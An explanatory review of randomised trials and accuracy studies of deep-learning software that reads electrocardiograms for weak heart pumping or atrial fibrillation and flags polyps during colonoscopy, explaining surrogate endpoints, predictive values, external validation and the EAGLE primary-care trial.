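# Randomised trials of AI-read electrocardiograms and AI-assisted colonoscopy: what they show about benefit to patients

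## The two tools and what counts as benefit

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which a nurse or technician takes in a few minutes with electrodes on the chest and limbs. A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Both tests are routine, and companies and university hospitals have built software to detect signs of a weak heart on the ECG and small growths on the colonoscopy video that a doctor may overlook. The software uses deep learning, a form of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its own rules from large numbers of labelled examples. Researchers have tested both kinds of software in many randomised trials, and the main question is whether accurate reading of a recording improves patients' health.

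### Weak hearts and the ECG

With each heartbeat, an electrical signal spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. A standard ECG records this signal from twelve angles for about ten seconds. Doctors check the recording for abnormal rhythms, problems with how the signal travels through the heart, and heart attacks. A particularly urgent finding is STEMI, a heart attack with a characteristic ECG change, which is usually treated by reopening a blocked artery as fast as possible.

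Doctors describe how well the heart pumps by the ejection fraction (EF), the share of blood that the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. An ECG does not measure EF, so doctors use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Most of the trials of ECG software count an EF of 50% or less as low. Many people with a low EF feel well, so neither they nor their doctors have a reason to check it. An ordinary reading of their ECG may not show signs of it either.

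The case for screening people without symptoms depends on treatment. Sau and Ng (2023), in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, think it may be appropriate to screen the general population for weak pumping of the heart that causes no symptoms, because the condition is common and the treatments are highly effective. Drugs can slow the decline before the breathlessness and swelling of heart failure begin. They are more doubtful about screening for rare diseases that lack established treatments, where a finding may bring the patient little more than worry and further tests.

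ECG machines have printed automatic interpretations for many years. The older programs apply rules that people wrote, such as printing "first degree heart block" if the delay between the activation of the upper and lower chambers exceeds 200 milliseconds. A deep network uses the whole trace, and its developers don't specify which features matter. To build one for low EF, researchers collect ECGs from patients who had an echocardiogram soon afterwards and label each ECG with the result of the scan. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that turns an ECG into a probability of low EF. A training program compares that probability with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of recordings.

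Researchers keep some recordings out of training. They use a validation set to choose between versions of the network, and a test set, which played no part in development, to measure accuracy. Ideally they also test it on recordings from another hospital, since a network can do well on patients like those it trained on and badly on others. They then pick a cut-off, and any ECG that scores above it counts as positive. A positive result is only a suspicion, and an echocardiogram has to confirm it.

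A network can score well on stored data for reasons that have nothing to do with the disease, and it is hard to find out which features it relies on. Sau and Ng cite a review of networks that looked for covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many of these networks relied on details outside the lungs, such as the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which staff tend to use for sicker patients.

### Polyps on a live video

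Before a colonoscopy, the patient empties the bowel with strong laxatives. The doctor, called an endoscopist, advances a tube to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while checking the lining on a monitor for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are harmless. Adenomas are polyps that are also benign, but some become cancer over the years, and many colorectal cancers begin this way, according to *Comparison of the Ability of Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Systems and Endoscopists*. The endoscopist removes suspicious polyps during the same examination, and a pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope to determine which were adenomas.

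There is good reason to think that removing adenomas prevents cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a population study in which people who had had a colonoscopy in the previous ten years were 77% less likely to develop colorectal cancer. It also cites the long follow-up of the National Polyp Study, an American study of patients who had adenomas removed, which estimated a 53% reduction in deaths from colorectal cancer over a median of 15.8 years. Neither figure comes from a comparison of randomised groups, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who attend for colonoscopy.

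Endoscopists also miss adenomas. Antzoulas and colleagues report that they miss 20% to 26% in routine practice, and a higher share of growths that are tiny, flat or on the right side of the bowel. *Comparison of the Ability* attributes 60% to 80% of cancers that appear after a complete colonoscopy to overlooked growths. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps* reports that ADR ranges from 7% to 53% between individual doctors.

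Computer-aided detection, or CADe, is meant to reduce these misses. Developers train a network on colonoscopy images in which people have marked every polyp. During the examination, the software processes the video in real time and raises an alert when something looks like a polyp. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes the alerts as visual or audible. Most often the software draws a box on the screen. In the German trial *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, the box appeared on the endoscopist's main monitor. The endoscopist looks at the spot, decides whether it is a polyp, a fold or a bubble, and removes it or moves on. The software has only the camera's picture, so it cannot mark a polyp that lies behind a fold or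 under stool, and it does not make a hurried examination more thorough.

### From the software to the patient

Neither tool treats patients, so a correct output benefits them only if several other steps follow. The clinician has to see the output and act on it, the action has to lead to a diagnosis or the removal of a growth, the patient has to receive any further treatment they need, and the treatment has to prevent a death or a cancer. Researchers can measure success at any of these steps, and the value of a positive trial depends a good deal on which step they chose.

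| Step | ECG software: what trials and studies measure | CADe: what trials and studies measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Agreement with an echocardiogram | Share of polyps marked on stored video |
| Clinician sees it | Share of alerts that clinicians open | Seldom measured, as the box is on the screen |
| Clinician acts | Echocardiograms ordered, visits to a cardiologist | Time spent inspecting the bowel |
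| Diagnosis or removal | New diagnoses of low EF | ADR, adenomas per colonoscopy, adenoma miss rate |
| Treatment | Prescriptions, minutes until a blocked artery is open | Removal itself, and how soon the next colonoscopy follows |
| Outcome | Deaths, heart attacks, strokes | Colorectal cancers and deaths from them |

An invented example shows how much of the possible benefit can be lost. Suppose 100 people with an undiagnosed low EF have an ECG, and the software flags 90 of them. Doctors read the alert for 72, order an echocardiogram for 36 and start treatment for 24. If treatment saves one life for every 12 people treated over the next few years, the software has prevented two deaths, or fewer if some of the 24 would have been diagnosed anyway. Persuading doctors to order more echocardiograms would change this result much more than improving the network to flag 95 people instead of 90.

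A trial that counts diagnoses can therefore be positive with a few thousand patients, while one that counts deaths would need far more patients or years. This is the practical reason so many trials stop early in the chain and use a surrogate outcome, which is easier to count and stands in for what patients care about. New diagnoses and ADR are both surrogates. Process measures are closely related and record how care ran, such as how long a step took or how many scans doctors ordered. A shorter wait for a blocked artery to be reopened is closely tied to survival, but an extra echocardiogram is much less so and on its own only adds expense.

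Alerts can also harm patients in the same way, through the care that follows. A false alert on an ECG sends a healthy person for a scan, and a false alert during colonoscopy may lead an endoscopist to remove harmless tissue. Even a correct alert can do harm if it finds a condition that would never have troubled the patient, which doctors call overdiagnosis. If a trial's only endpoint is the number of findings, its results cannot show which findings were useful.

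The two tools also differ in how soon an alert can lead to treatment and how soon treatment can benefit the patient. With CADe, the alert, the doctor's response and the removal all happen within minutes in one room. But an adenoma may take many years to become a cancer, if it ever does, so the benefit of removing it may come only years later. With ECG software, the alert may go unread or the patient may skip the scan, but heart failure can kill within months, so a trial has some chance of detecting a benefit.

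### How to read a trial's numbers

Accuracy studies report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. If a hypothetical test with 90% for both is used on 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a low EF, it flags 18 of the 20 and 98 of the 980 others. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease, is therefore 18 out of 116, or about 16%. In a heart clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have a low EF, the same test flags 180 of them and 80 of the others, and the PPV rises to 69%. A developer who quotes only sensitivity and specificity leaves out the figure that matters most to a family doctor.

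Randomisation means that chance decides who gets the tool. Without it, doctors might use the software mainly for their most difficult patients, and the software would then be associated with bad results. Randomisation makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Cluster-randomised trials allocate whole teams or hospitals instead of individual patients. Sau and Ng report that the first trial of ECG software randomised 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. If each doctor had received alerts for only half of their patients, the alerts might have made them more watchful with the other half too.

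Blinding means that people in a trial do not know who is in which group. Drug trials can use a dummy pill, but blinding is difficult in colonoscopy because the endoscopist can see the boxes on the screen. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Versus Standard Colonoscopy*, a review of 12 trials, found none that had blinded its endoscopists. Antzoulas and colleagues note that a doctor who knows the software is running may inspect the bowel differently or withdraw the tube at a different pace. They point to one Chinese trial that avoided this problem by running a sham system in the comparison group. Lack of blinding matters less when the endpoint leaves no room for judgement, as with death. It also matters less when a pathologist confirms every adenoma, though it can still change how hard the endoscopist looks.

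A risk ratio is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, so 1 means no difference. It doesn't show how common the event was to begin with. Shinozaki and colleagues convert one CADe product's risk ratio of 1.18 for finding at least one adenoma into numbers of people. In a screening population where doctors find an adenoma in 250 of every 1,000 people, the software would raise that to 295. That is 45 more people, or one more for about every 23 colonoscopies. Where the starting figure is 500 per 1,000, as it may be among people whose stool test showed hidden blood, the same ratio means 90 more.

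Odds ratios need care because they are close to risk ratios only when events are rare. When events are common, odds ratios are further from 1. If the ADR rises from 50% to 60%, the risk ratio is 1.2 and the odds ratio is 1.5. Hazard ratios and incidence rate ratios also compare two groups, but they account for the time over which the events happened.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit reasonably well with the data. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials of software that reads heart or brain images and supports doctors' decisions. Major events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths occurred in 3.2% of patients in the software groups and 4.3% in the others, a risk ratio of 0.74 with an interval from 0.58 to 0.96. The true reduction could be as large as 42% or as small as 4%. An interval that includes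 1 is compatible with no effect. This one stops just short of 1, and the result lost statistical significance when any one of the three trials was left out.

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they used the tool. In an English trial, a program searched health records for people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the researchers invited those people for tests. Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, report that 5.63% of all the high-risk people in the invited group were diagnosed, against 4.93% in the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who took the tests, 9.41% were diagnosed. But people who turn up for a test differ from people who do not,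 so randomisation no longer makes them comparable with the comparison group. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues nevertheless list the larger figure among the "consistent clinical benefits" of ECG software. Ong and colleagues count the same trial as having no significant effect, which is the safer reading.

### The trials so far

The fullest count of randomised trials of AI in cardiovascular care is by Ong and colleagues, who searched up to April 2026 and found 31. Nine of them used software that analyses signals, mostly ECGs. The 31 trials included 1,685,717 patients, but one British trial accounted for 92% of them, and the median trial had 455.

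Of the 31 trials, 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit on their main endpoint, including two that aimed only to show that the software was no worse than usual care. Most of the endpoints were process measures or other intermediate steps, and all six trials that timed a procedure found that it went faster. Only three trials had a hard clinical outcome as their main endpoint. One measured deaths, another measured new strokes and other vascular events, and the third measured the return of an irregular rhythm. Of these three, only the trial that measured deaths tested an ECG alert. According to the review, 65% of trials had less than 12 months of follow-up, but that figure includes four with no fixed or stated follow-up.

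Ong and colleagues judged seven of the trials to have a low risk of bias, 15 to raise some concerns and nine to have a high risk. The most common weaknesses were open-label designs and the way researchers measured outcomes. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues reviewed 11 cardiology trials up to 2024 and found stronger gains in workflow than in patients' health. None of the 11 trials included patients' own reports of how they felt.

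Gastroenterology has more trials, and they are more alike. Shinozaki and colleagues searched up to August 2025 and found 48 randomised trials of CADe, with 38,986 patients. Of these, 41 compared two separate groups of patients, and in the other seven each patient had two examinations in a row. The trials cover 16 products. In 29 trials, at least one author had a link to a manufacturer, defined broadly enough to include the loan of equipment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* attributes endoscopy's head start to standardised images, a clear task and outcomes that doctors record during ordinary care. The same convenience has kept the trials near the middle of the chain. An earlier review, *The utility of artificial intelligence in gastrointestinal oncology* (2025), counted 27 trials of AI in cancers of the digestive system. Detection was the main outcome in 25 of them, and 22 of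 the 27 (81%) met their main endpoint.

The colonoscopy trials look somewhat better in quality than the heart trials, though the comparison is loose because different reviewers rated the two sets. Antzoulas and colleagues rated none of the colonoscopy trials they assessed as having a high risk of bias, but they had some concerns about most of them because the endoscopists knew when the software was on. According to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, whether finding the extra adenomas leads to fewer cancers "remains unresolved".

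Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out a standard for reporting such trials, CONSORT-AI, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. It adds 14 items to the checklist that medical journals already use for randomised trials. The new items cover the software's purpose and version, how researchers chose its input and handled poor recordings, its output and how that contributed to clinical decisions, its errors, and whether others can obtain it.

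The typical heart trial in the review by Ong and colleagues met 57% of the 14 items, and none met all of them. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials from all of medicine and found a higher figure of 86%, but only 20% of those trials met the item on the software version. Missing version details make it harder to compare results over time, because companies update these products and a trial of an old version may be a poor guide to the one now on sale. Shinozaki and colleagues wanted to know whether newer CADe software does better than older software, but so few trials named the version that they had to use the year of publication instead.

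## Accuracy studies on stored recordings

Developers tested both kinds of software on stored recordings before anyone tried them on patients. Researchers run the software on old ECGs or colonoscopy videos and compare its output with the echocardiogram or pathologist's report already on file. Because they don't have to recruit patients or wait for outcomes, such a study can cover tens of thousands of people at little cost.

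Most ECG studies report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The software gives each ECG a score and flags those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more patients with the disease but also flags more patients without it, and the curve plots that trade-off for every cut-off. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because an AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how common the disease is, it is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to what will happen in a clinic.

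### The Mayo Clinic models of 2019

Much of the ECG work goes back to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group with decades of digital records. In 2019 its researchers published a network designed to detect an EF of 35% or less, a lower cutoff than the 50% used in most later trials. They developed it on 44,959 patients who had had both an ECG and an echocardiogram, and tested it on 52,870 others. The AUROC was 0.93, with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) dates the beginning of the field to this study.

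Kim, Gala and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* that only about 35% of the flagged patients had an EF below the limit. But 59% of the other flagged patients had an EF between 35% and 49%, so their hearts were also weak, though less so. Counting any EF below 50% as a hit raises the PPV to 63.4%. Among patients with a normal scan, those the software flagged were about four times as likely as the rest to develop a weak heart later, and about 10% of them did so within five years. Kim and colleagues think that some of these false alarms may reflect early damage that an echocardiogram cannot yet show. That is plausible, but it is hard for a doctor to act on. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, find little evidence on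 how to manage people whom a model marks as at future risk.

The second Mayo Clinic model was built to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, lower that risk. The irregular rhythm often comes and goes, so a ten-second ECG easily misses it. Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, trained a network to recognise people with the condition from an ECG taken while their rhythm was normal.

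The researchers used 649,931 normal-rhythm ECGs from 180,922 adults, recorded between 1993 and 2017. They classed patients as positive if any ECG had shown atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, and as negative if no ECG had shown either and the medical record contained no diagnostic code for atrial fibrillation. They excluded patients who had a code but no ECG to confirm it. For positive patients, they used normal-rhythm ECGs from 31 days before the first ECG showing fibrillation or flutter onwards, assuming that the underlying changes in the heart were already present by then. They randomly assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to validation and 20% to the test set.

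The test set included 36,280 patients, of whom 3,051 (8.4%) had atrial fibrillation. Using one normal ECG per patient, the network reached an AUROC of 0.87, with a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%. Taking the highest score from all of a patient's ECGs in the first month raised the AUROC to 0.90. With a single ECG, the network correctly flagged about 2,410 patients and wrongly flagged about 6,810, a PPV of 26%.

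Some of those false alarms were probably correct detections because, as Attia and colleagues point out, some "negative" patients must have had episodes that no ECG had caught. The task was also easier than real screening, which has to find people before anyone has recorded an episode. More than half of the positive patients' test ECGs came within a week of their first recorded episode, and some came after it. When the researchers used only ECGs taken after the first episode, the AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.90. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, also found especially high accuracy when they included such recordings. In the prospective studies that Lin and colleagues list, the PPV for atrial fibrillation was only 7.3% to 7.6%.

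### Polyps on images and video

Early polyp detectors did no better than doctors. *Big Data in Gastroenterology Research* describes a 2016 program that recognised polyps by their shape and surroundings, with a sensitivity between 48% and 88%. In a later trial during 55 screening colonoscopies, another system had a polyp detection rate of about 51%, compared with 56% for routine colonoscopy. That system did badly on small and flat polyps because its developers had trained it mainly on large ones.

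Deep learning improved these figures quickly. In 2018 Wang and colleagues published a network trained on 5,545 images from 1,290 patients. The network became the basis of EndoScreener, a product of the Shanghai company Wision AI. *Computer aided detection for laterally spreading tumors and sessile serrated adenomas* explains that the network calculates the probability that each pixel belongs to a polyp.

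*Scope of Artificial Intelligence in Screening and Diagnosis of Colorectal Cancer* reports that the software had a sensitivity of 94.38% per image and a specificity of 95.92% on 27,113 images from 1,138 other patients. On a public collection of 612 polyp images, its sensitivity was lower, at 88.24%. On video, it marked the polyp in 91.64% of the frames that showed one, and it marked every polyp at least once, a sensitivity of 100% per polyp. Its specificity on video was 95.40% per frame.

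Even at that specificity, the endoscopist would see more than one wrongly marked frame a second on average, because the software processes 25 frames a second and wrongly marks 4.6% of clean ones. Developers can remove many of these errors by checking each frame against its neighbours. In *Real-time detection of colon polyps during colonoscopy using deep learning*, a filter of this kind cut the false positive rate of another detector from 12.5% to 6.3%. That detector had a sensitivity of 96.7% on its developers' own test images and 90.2% on the same public collection, a drop of about six points, as in the 2018 study.

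### What 100% per polyp leaves out

A polyp usually stays in view for many frames, and it counts as detected if the software marks it in one of them. At 25 frames a second, the software has 100 chances to mark a polyp that is visible for four seconds.

The choice of clips is a bigger problem. Researchers can only cut a clip around a polyp that somebody found, usually the endoscopist who did the examination. The test therefore consists mostly of polyps that doctors found without help, and software marking them would not have changed anything for those patients. CADe is meant to catch polyps that cross the screen unnoticed, and the clips include few of these, if any.

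Suppose 100 patients have 200 adenomas between them and their doctors find 150. Of the 50 they miss, 30 never come into the camera's view and 20 appear on the screen without anyone noticing. Perfect software marks all 20. If the doctors respond to 15 marks, and 10 of those adenomas belong to patients who have already had another one removed, the software raises the number of patients with at least one detected adenoma by five. If the doctors were less attentive and overlooked 40 visible adenomas instead of 20, the same software might raise it by ten, although its sensitivity on clips would be 100% in both cases.

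Unedited recordings are a better test because they include everything the camera captured. *Real-time detection of colon polyps* used 15 of them. The software marked all 38 polyps that the endoscopists had found and seven more, an increase of 18%. A recording can't show whether the endoscopist would have reacted to the seven extra marks. If nobody removed those polyps, pathologists could not determine how many were adenomas.

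*On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* raises a further objection to the 2018 figures. Wang and colleagues reported results separately for images with and without polyps. The first set can contain no true negatives and the second no true positives, so other measures calculated from either set alone give a distorted picture of how the software performs. PPV, for example, depends on the mix of images with and without polyps, and most frames in a real examination show no polyp.

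### One in 14, or one in three

The mix of sick and healthy people matters just as much for the ECG. Lin and colleagues list a Taiwanese study of 7,645 outpatients with no history of heart failure. In the hospital group where the developers had built the model, its AUROC was 0.984, its sensitivity 92.6% and its specificity 93.8%, but its PPV was 6.9%.

Most alerts are false because a low EF was rare in these patients. The published figures imply that about 50 in every 10,000 had one. The model correctly flags about 46 of the 50 (92.6%) and wrongly flags about 617 of the other 9,950 (6.2%). Of the 663 people with an alert, only 46, or about one in 14, have a low EF.

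Among hospital inpatients, Lin and colleagues report a PPV of 34.2% for the same kind of software in a randomised trial by Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. Sensitivity was 76.0% and specificity 85.2%, clearly worse than in the outpatients. These figures imply that about 919 of every 10,000 inpatients had a low EF.

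| Per 10,000 people tested | Outpatients | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| People with a low EF | 50 | 919 |
| Correctly flagged | 46 | 698 |
| Missed | 4 | 221 |
| Wrongly flagged | 617 | 1,344 |
| Echocardiograms per case found, if everyone flagged has one | 14 | 3 |
| PPV | 7% | 34% |

A positive result was therefore more likely to be correct in the study where the test was less accurate. The comparison is rough because the outpatient study used a stricter cutoff for low EF. To reach a PPV of 34% in the outpatients at the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

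The software can still be useful with a PPV of 7%, because a flagged outpatient is about 14 times as likely as the average one to have a low EF, and an echocardiogram is a safe test. But somebody has to pay for and carry out 14 scans for each case found, and 13 of the people scanned have to wait to learn that their EF is not low. Lin and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use the software first in groups where low EF is more common.

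Both studies also counted only patients who had an echocardiogram within about a month of the ECG, because the AI's reading can't be checked without a scan. Doctors order scans for patients they are worried about, so the patients without one were probably healthier, and the PPV among all outpatients may be lower still. Shaulian and colleagues warn of this bias in studies of valve disease and of amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. It applies to any study whose labels come from scans that doctors chose to order.

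### When the software moves to another hospital

A test set from the developers' own hospital comes from the same machines, staff and kind of patients as the training data. The term "external validation" can mislead on this point. Kim and colleagues use it for a later test of the 2019 low-EF model on 16,056 adults, although the ECGs came from the Mayo Clinic's own laboratory. Sensitivity was 82.5% and specificity 86.8%, close to the original figures.

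The model did much worse on adults from two Russian cities. The AUROC fell to 0.82 and the sensitivity to 26.9%, so the software missed nearly three-quarters of the people with a low EF. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct, was still 97%. Only 0.6% of these adults had a low EF, so a program that never reported a low EF would have been 99.4% accurate.

The Taiwanese model for outpatients also performed worse in a second hospital. Its sensitivity fell from 92.6% to 63.6%, while its specificity held at 93.7%. In the example of 10,000 people, it would find 32 of the 50 cases instead of 46.

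Newer results for low EF are more consistent. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial successor of the 2019 Mayo Clinic model, which now sets the limit for low EF at 40%. They used four American centres that had played no part in its main training, and fixed the software and its cut-off beforehand. Among 13,960 patients, 7.9% had a low EF. The AUROC was 0.92, the sensitivity 84.5%, the specificity 83.6% and the PPV 30.5%. Sensitivity and specificity were both above 80% at every centre, and they found no difference in accuracy between racial groups. The United States Food and Drug Administration cleared the device based on this study. Its maker, Anumana, paid for the work, and the Mayo Clinic, which analysed the data, may profit from sales.

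The headline figures leave out 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs because they failed the software's quality checks, 1,719 of them because of the ECG machine's signal filter setting. If all 2,040 are counted as wrong answers, the sensitivity falls to 76.5% and the specificity to 72.7%. A hospital whose machines use the incompatible setting would get no answer for many patients. About a quarter of the patients in the study already had a history of heart failure, so a correct alert may not have been new information in their cases.

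*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pools this study with four other external tests, covering 101,875 patients in all. The combined sensitivity was 86% and specificity 79%. One of the four, *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, used 42,291 pairs of ECGs and scans from Leipzig. The AUROC was 0.88 overall, but lower in patients with a fast pulse, atrial fibrillation or slow conduction through the ventricles, all of which are common in people with heart disease.

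Independent comparisons of rival models are scarce because developers rarely share them. Croon, Boonstra and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram Models for Detection of Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, found 51 published models and judged the risk of bias to be high, mainly because the papers described their patients poorly and lacked independent tests. They invited the developers to submit their models, and four groups did, from Korea, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The four models reached AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.93 on the same 1,203 patients, all of whom had had a cardiac MRI scan. That all four could detect a weak heart in new patients is good evidence that the ECG contains real signs of the condition. However, the groups that agreed to an outside test may have had better models than those that did not.

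Accuracy figures have changed little since 2019, despite more data. HealthDay's *AI Can Accurately Detect Left Ventricular Dysfunction From Electrocardiograms* (2026) reports that a new model from Wake Forest University had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting an EF below 40%. Its developers validated it with nearly 1.08 million ECGs.

Models that predict future events generalise less well. Lin and colleagues compared models that use an ECG to predict death or atrial fibrillation years ahead, and found that the AUROC fell by 5% to 20% on outside data. One model for death within five years had an AUROC of 0.831 and a specificity of 75.8% at the hospital where researchers developed it. In 40,265 people in the UK Biobank, a large British research database, its AUROC was 0.654 and its specificity 32.8%. The model flagged 242 of every 1,000 five-year survivors at the first hospital and 672 of every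 1,000 in the UK Biobank.

In a new group of patients, the model may rank people less well, which lowers the AUROC. The whole group's scores may also be higher or lower than before, which makes the old cut-off wrong even if the ranking is still good. A hospital can correct this second problem by choosing its own cut-off, but it needs local patients with known outcomes. For a five-year prediction, that means old ECGs and five years of records. The rarity of deaths in the new group cannot by itself explain the fall in specificity, because specificity does not depend directly on how common the outcome is.

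### After the alert

Accuracy studies on stored recordings test the software after the care has ended. The doctor has already ordered an echocardiogram or decided against it, and the endoscopist has removed the polyp or left it in place. The software's findings come too late to change these decisions, so even a flawless accuracy study cannot show whether clinicians would respond to the software.

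Doctors may not always act on the alerts. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. An alert for a low EF is also hard to check. If software reports a STEMI, a colour map can point to the part of the trace that triggered the alert, and a cardiologist can see the change there. For a low EF, the map may highlight a stretch of the trace that looks ordinary to any doctor, who then has to take the result on trust. Among outpatients, 13 out of 14 low-EF alerts will be wrong.

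Stored data also cannot show whether acting on an alert helps patients; that takes a randomised trial. Every patient in the low-EF test sets had already had a scan, and their doctors could treat them based on the result. The software would have helped only those it got diagnosed sooner, and only if earlier treatment made a difference.

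## ECG trials that counted new diagnoses

The simplest way to test an ECG alert is to give it to some doctors and not others, then count the patients each group diagnoses. Researchers have done this for low EF in American primary care, a Taiwanese hospital and Nigerian maternity care, and have run similar trials for atrial fibrillation and liver disease. Doctors with the software generally found more disease, though in different ways. In Nigeria, much of the gain came from the design of the trial.

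### EAGLE: an email to the family doctor

The first of these trials, EAGLE, tested the Mayo Clinic's low-EF model. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), the researchers randomised 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals. The trial covered 22,641 adults who had an ECG in routine care and had no history of heart failure. The software read every ECG in both groups, but only the 181 clinicians on the alert teams saw its results, while the 177 on the other teams gave their usual care. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose clinicians knew about the flag with those whose clinicians did not.

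When the software flagged an ECG, the patient's primary care clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. The full report was in the patient's electronic record. Clinicians could decline, but those who neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason for declining received reminders, which *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* describes as weekly.

The main endpoint was a new diagnosis of an EF of 50% or less within 90 days of the ECG. The alert teams made this diagnosis in 2.1% of their patients and the other teams in 1.6%, an odds ratio of 1.32. The difference is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 people who had an ECG. The trial's abstract gives a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.01 to 1.61, but Ong and colleagues give 1.08 to 1.61, which fits the other published figures better.

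The software flagged about 6% of patients in each group. Of these, 19.5% received a new diagnosis on the alert teams and 14.5% on the other teams. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the counts behind these percentages in a later study of the trial's costs, *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. Even with repeated reminders, only 343 of 692 flagged patients (49.6%) on the alert teams had an echocardiogram, compared with 253 of 664 (38.1%) on the other teams. The alerts therefore led to about 80 extra scans among flagged patients, and those scans produced about 35 extra diagnoses, which is a good yield for a safe test.

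The alerts explain only part of the overall gain. The published percentages imply about 58 extra diagnoses on the alert teams, so about 23 of them were in patients the software had cleared. Rounding makes these figures rough, but Thao and colleagues report the same pattern for an EF of 40% or less. Among cleared patients, for whom no email was sent, doctors found 24 such cases on the alert teams and 14 on the others, although both groups of doctors scanned almost the same share of these patients (17.3% and 17.0%). The difference may be due to chance, or the trial may have made clinicians on the alert teams more watchful.

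### What was EAGLE's positive predictive value?

Reviews differ widely on how often an alert in EAGLE was correct. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a positive predictive value of about 19.5% among patients who had a scan after an alert. Lin and colleagues give 71.1% for the same patients, but neither figure is right.

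The 19.5% is the share of all 692 flagged patients who received a new diagnosis (about 135 people). About half of the 692 had no scan, so nobody knows how many of them had a low EF. Among the 343 who were scanned, the PPV was about 39% (135/343).

The 71.1% appears to come from mixing up two groups of patients. It corresponds to 244 diagnoses among the 343 flagged patients who had a scan. But 244 is also 2.1% of the 11,573 patients on the alert teams, which matches the total number of diagnoses on those teams, including those in patients the software had cleared. Dividing that total by the 343 scanned patients has no clinical meaning.

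Even 39% is probably too high for flagged patients as a whole, because doctors tend to scan the people they are most worried about. The true figure most likely lies between 19.5%, if none of the unscanned patients had a low EF, and 39%, if they were as likely to have one as the scanned patients.

### What clinicians thought of the alerts

Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 clinicians, mostly in groups, after they had used the tool in the trial. The clinicians came from the five teams that had followed the recommendations most often and the five that had followed them least. All of them understood what the tool was for. Some thought it improved care ("I woulda missed it," one said of a diagnosis), and others found it unnecessary or costly.

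Much of the clinicians' criticism concerned how the alert reached them. Security rules, regulations and technical barriers kept it out of the electronic record, so it came by email and clinicians had to find the patient's record themselves. They rarely opened the full report. The alert usually came when the patient was not there, and one clinician said following it up meant an extra half-hour phone call. Repeated reminders annoyed clinicians and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with.

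The system also sent every alert to the patient's primary care clinician, whoever had ordered the ECG. When a hospital doctor had ordered it, the primary care clinician didn't know who was responsible for the result. Some alerts concerned patients with known heart disease or with more urgent problems, such as end-stage liver failure. After a few alerts about known heart disease, one clinician "started almost disregarding" them.

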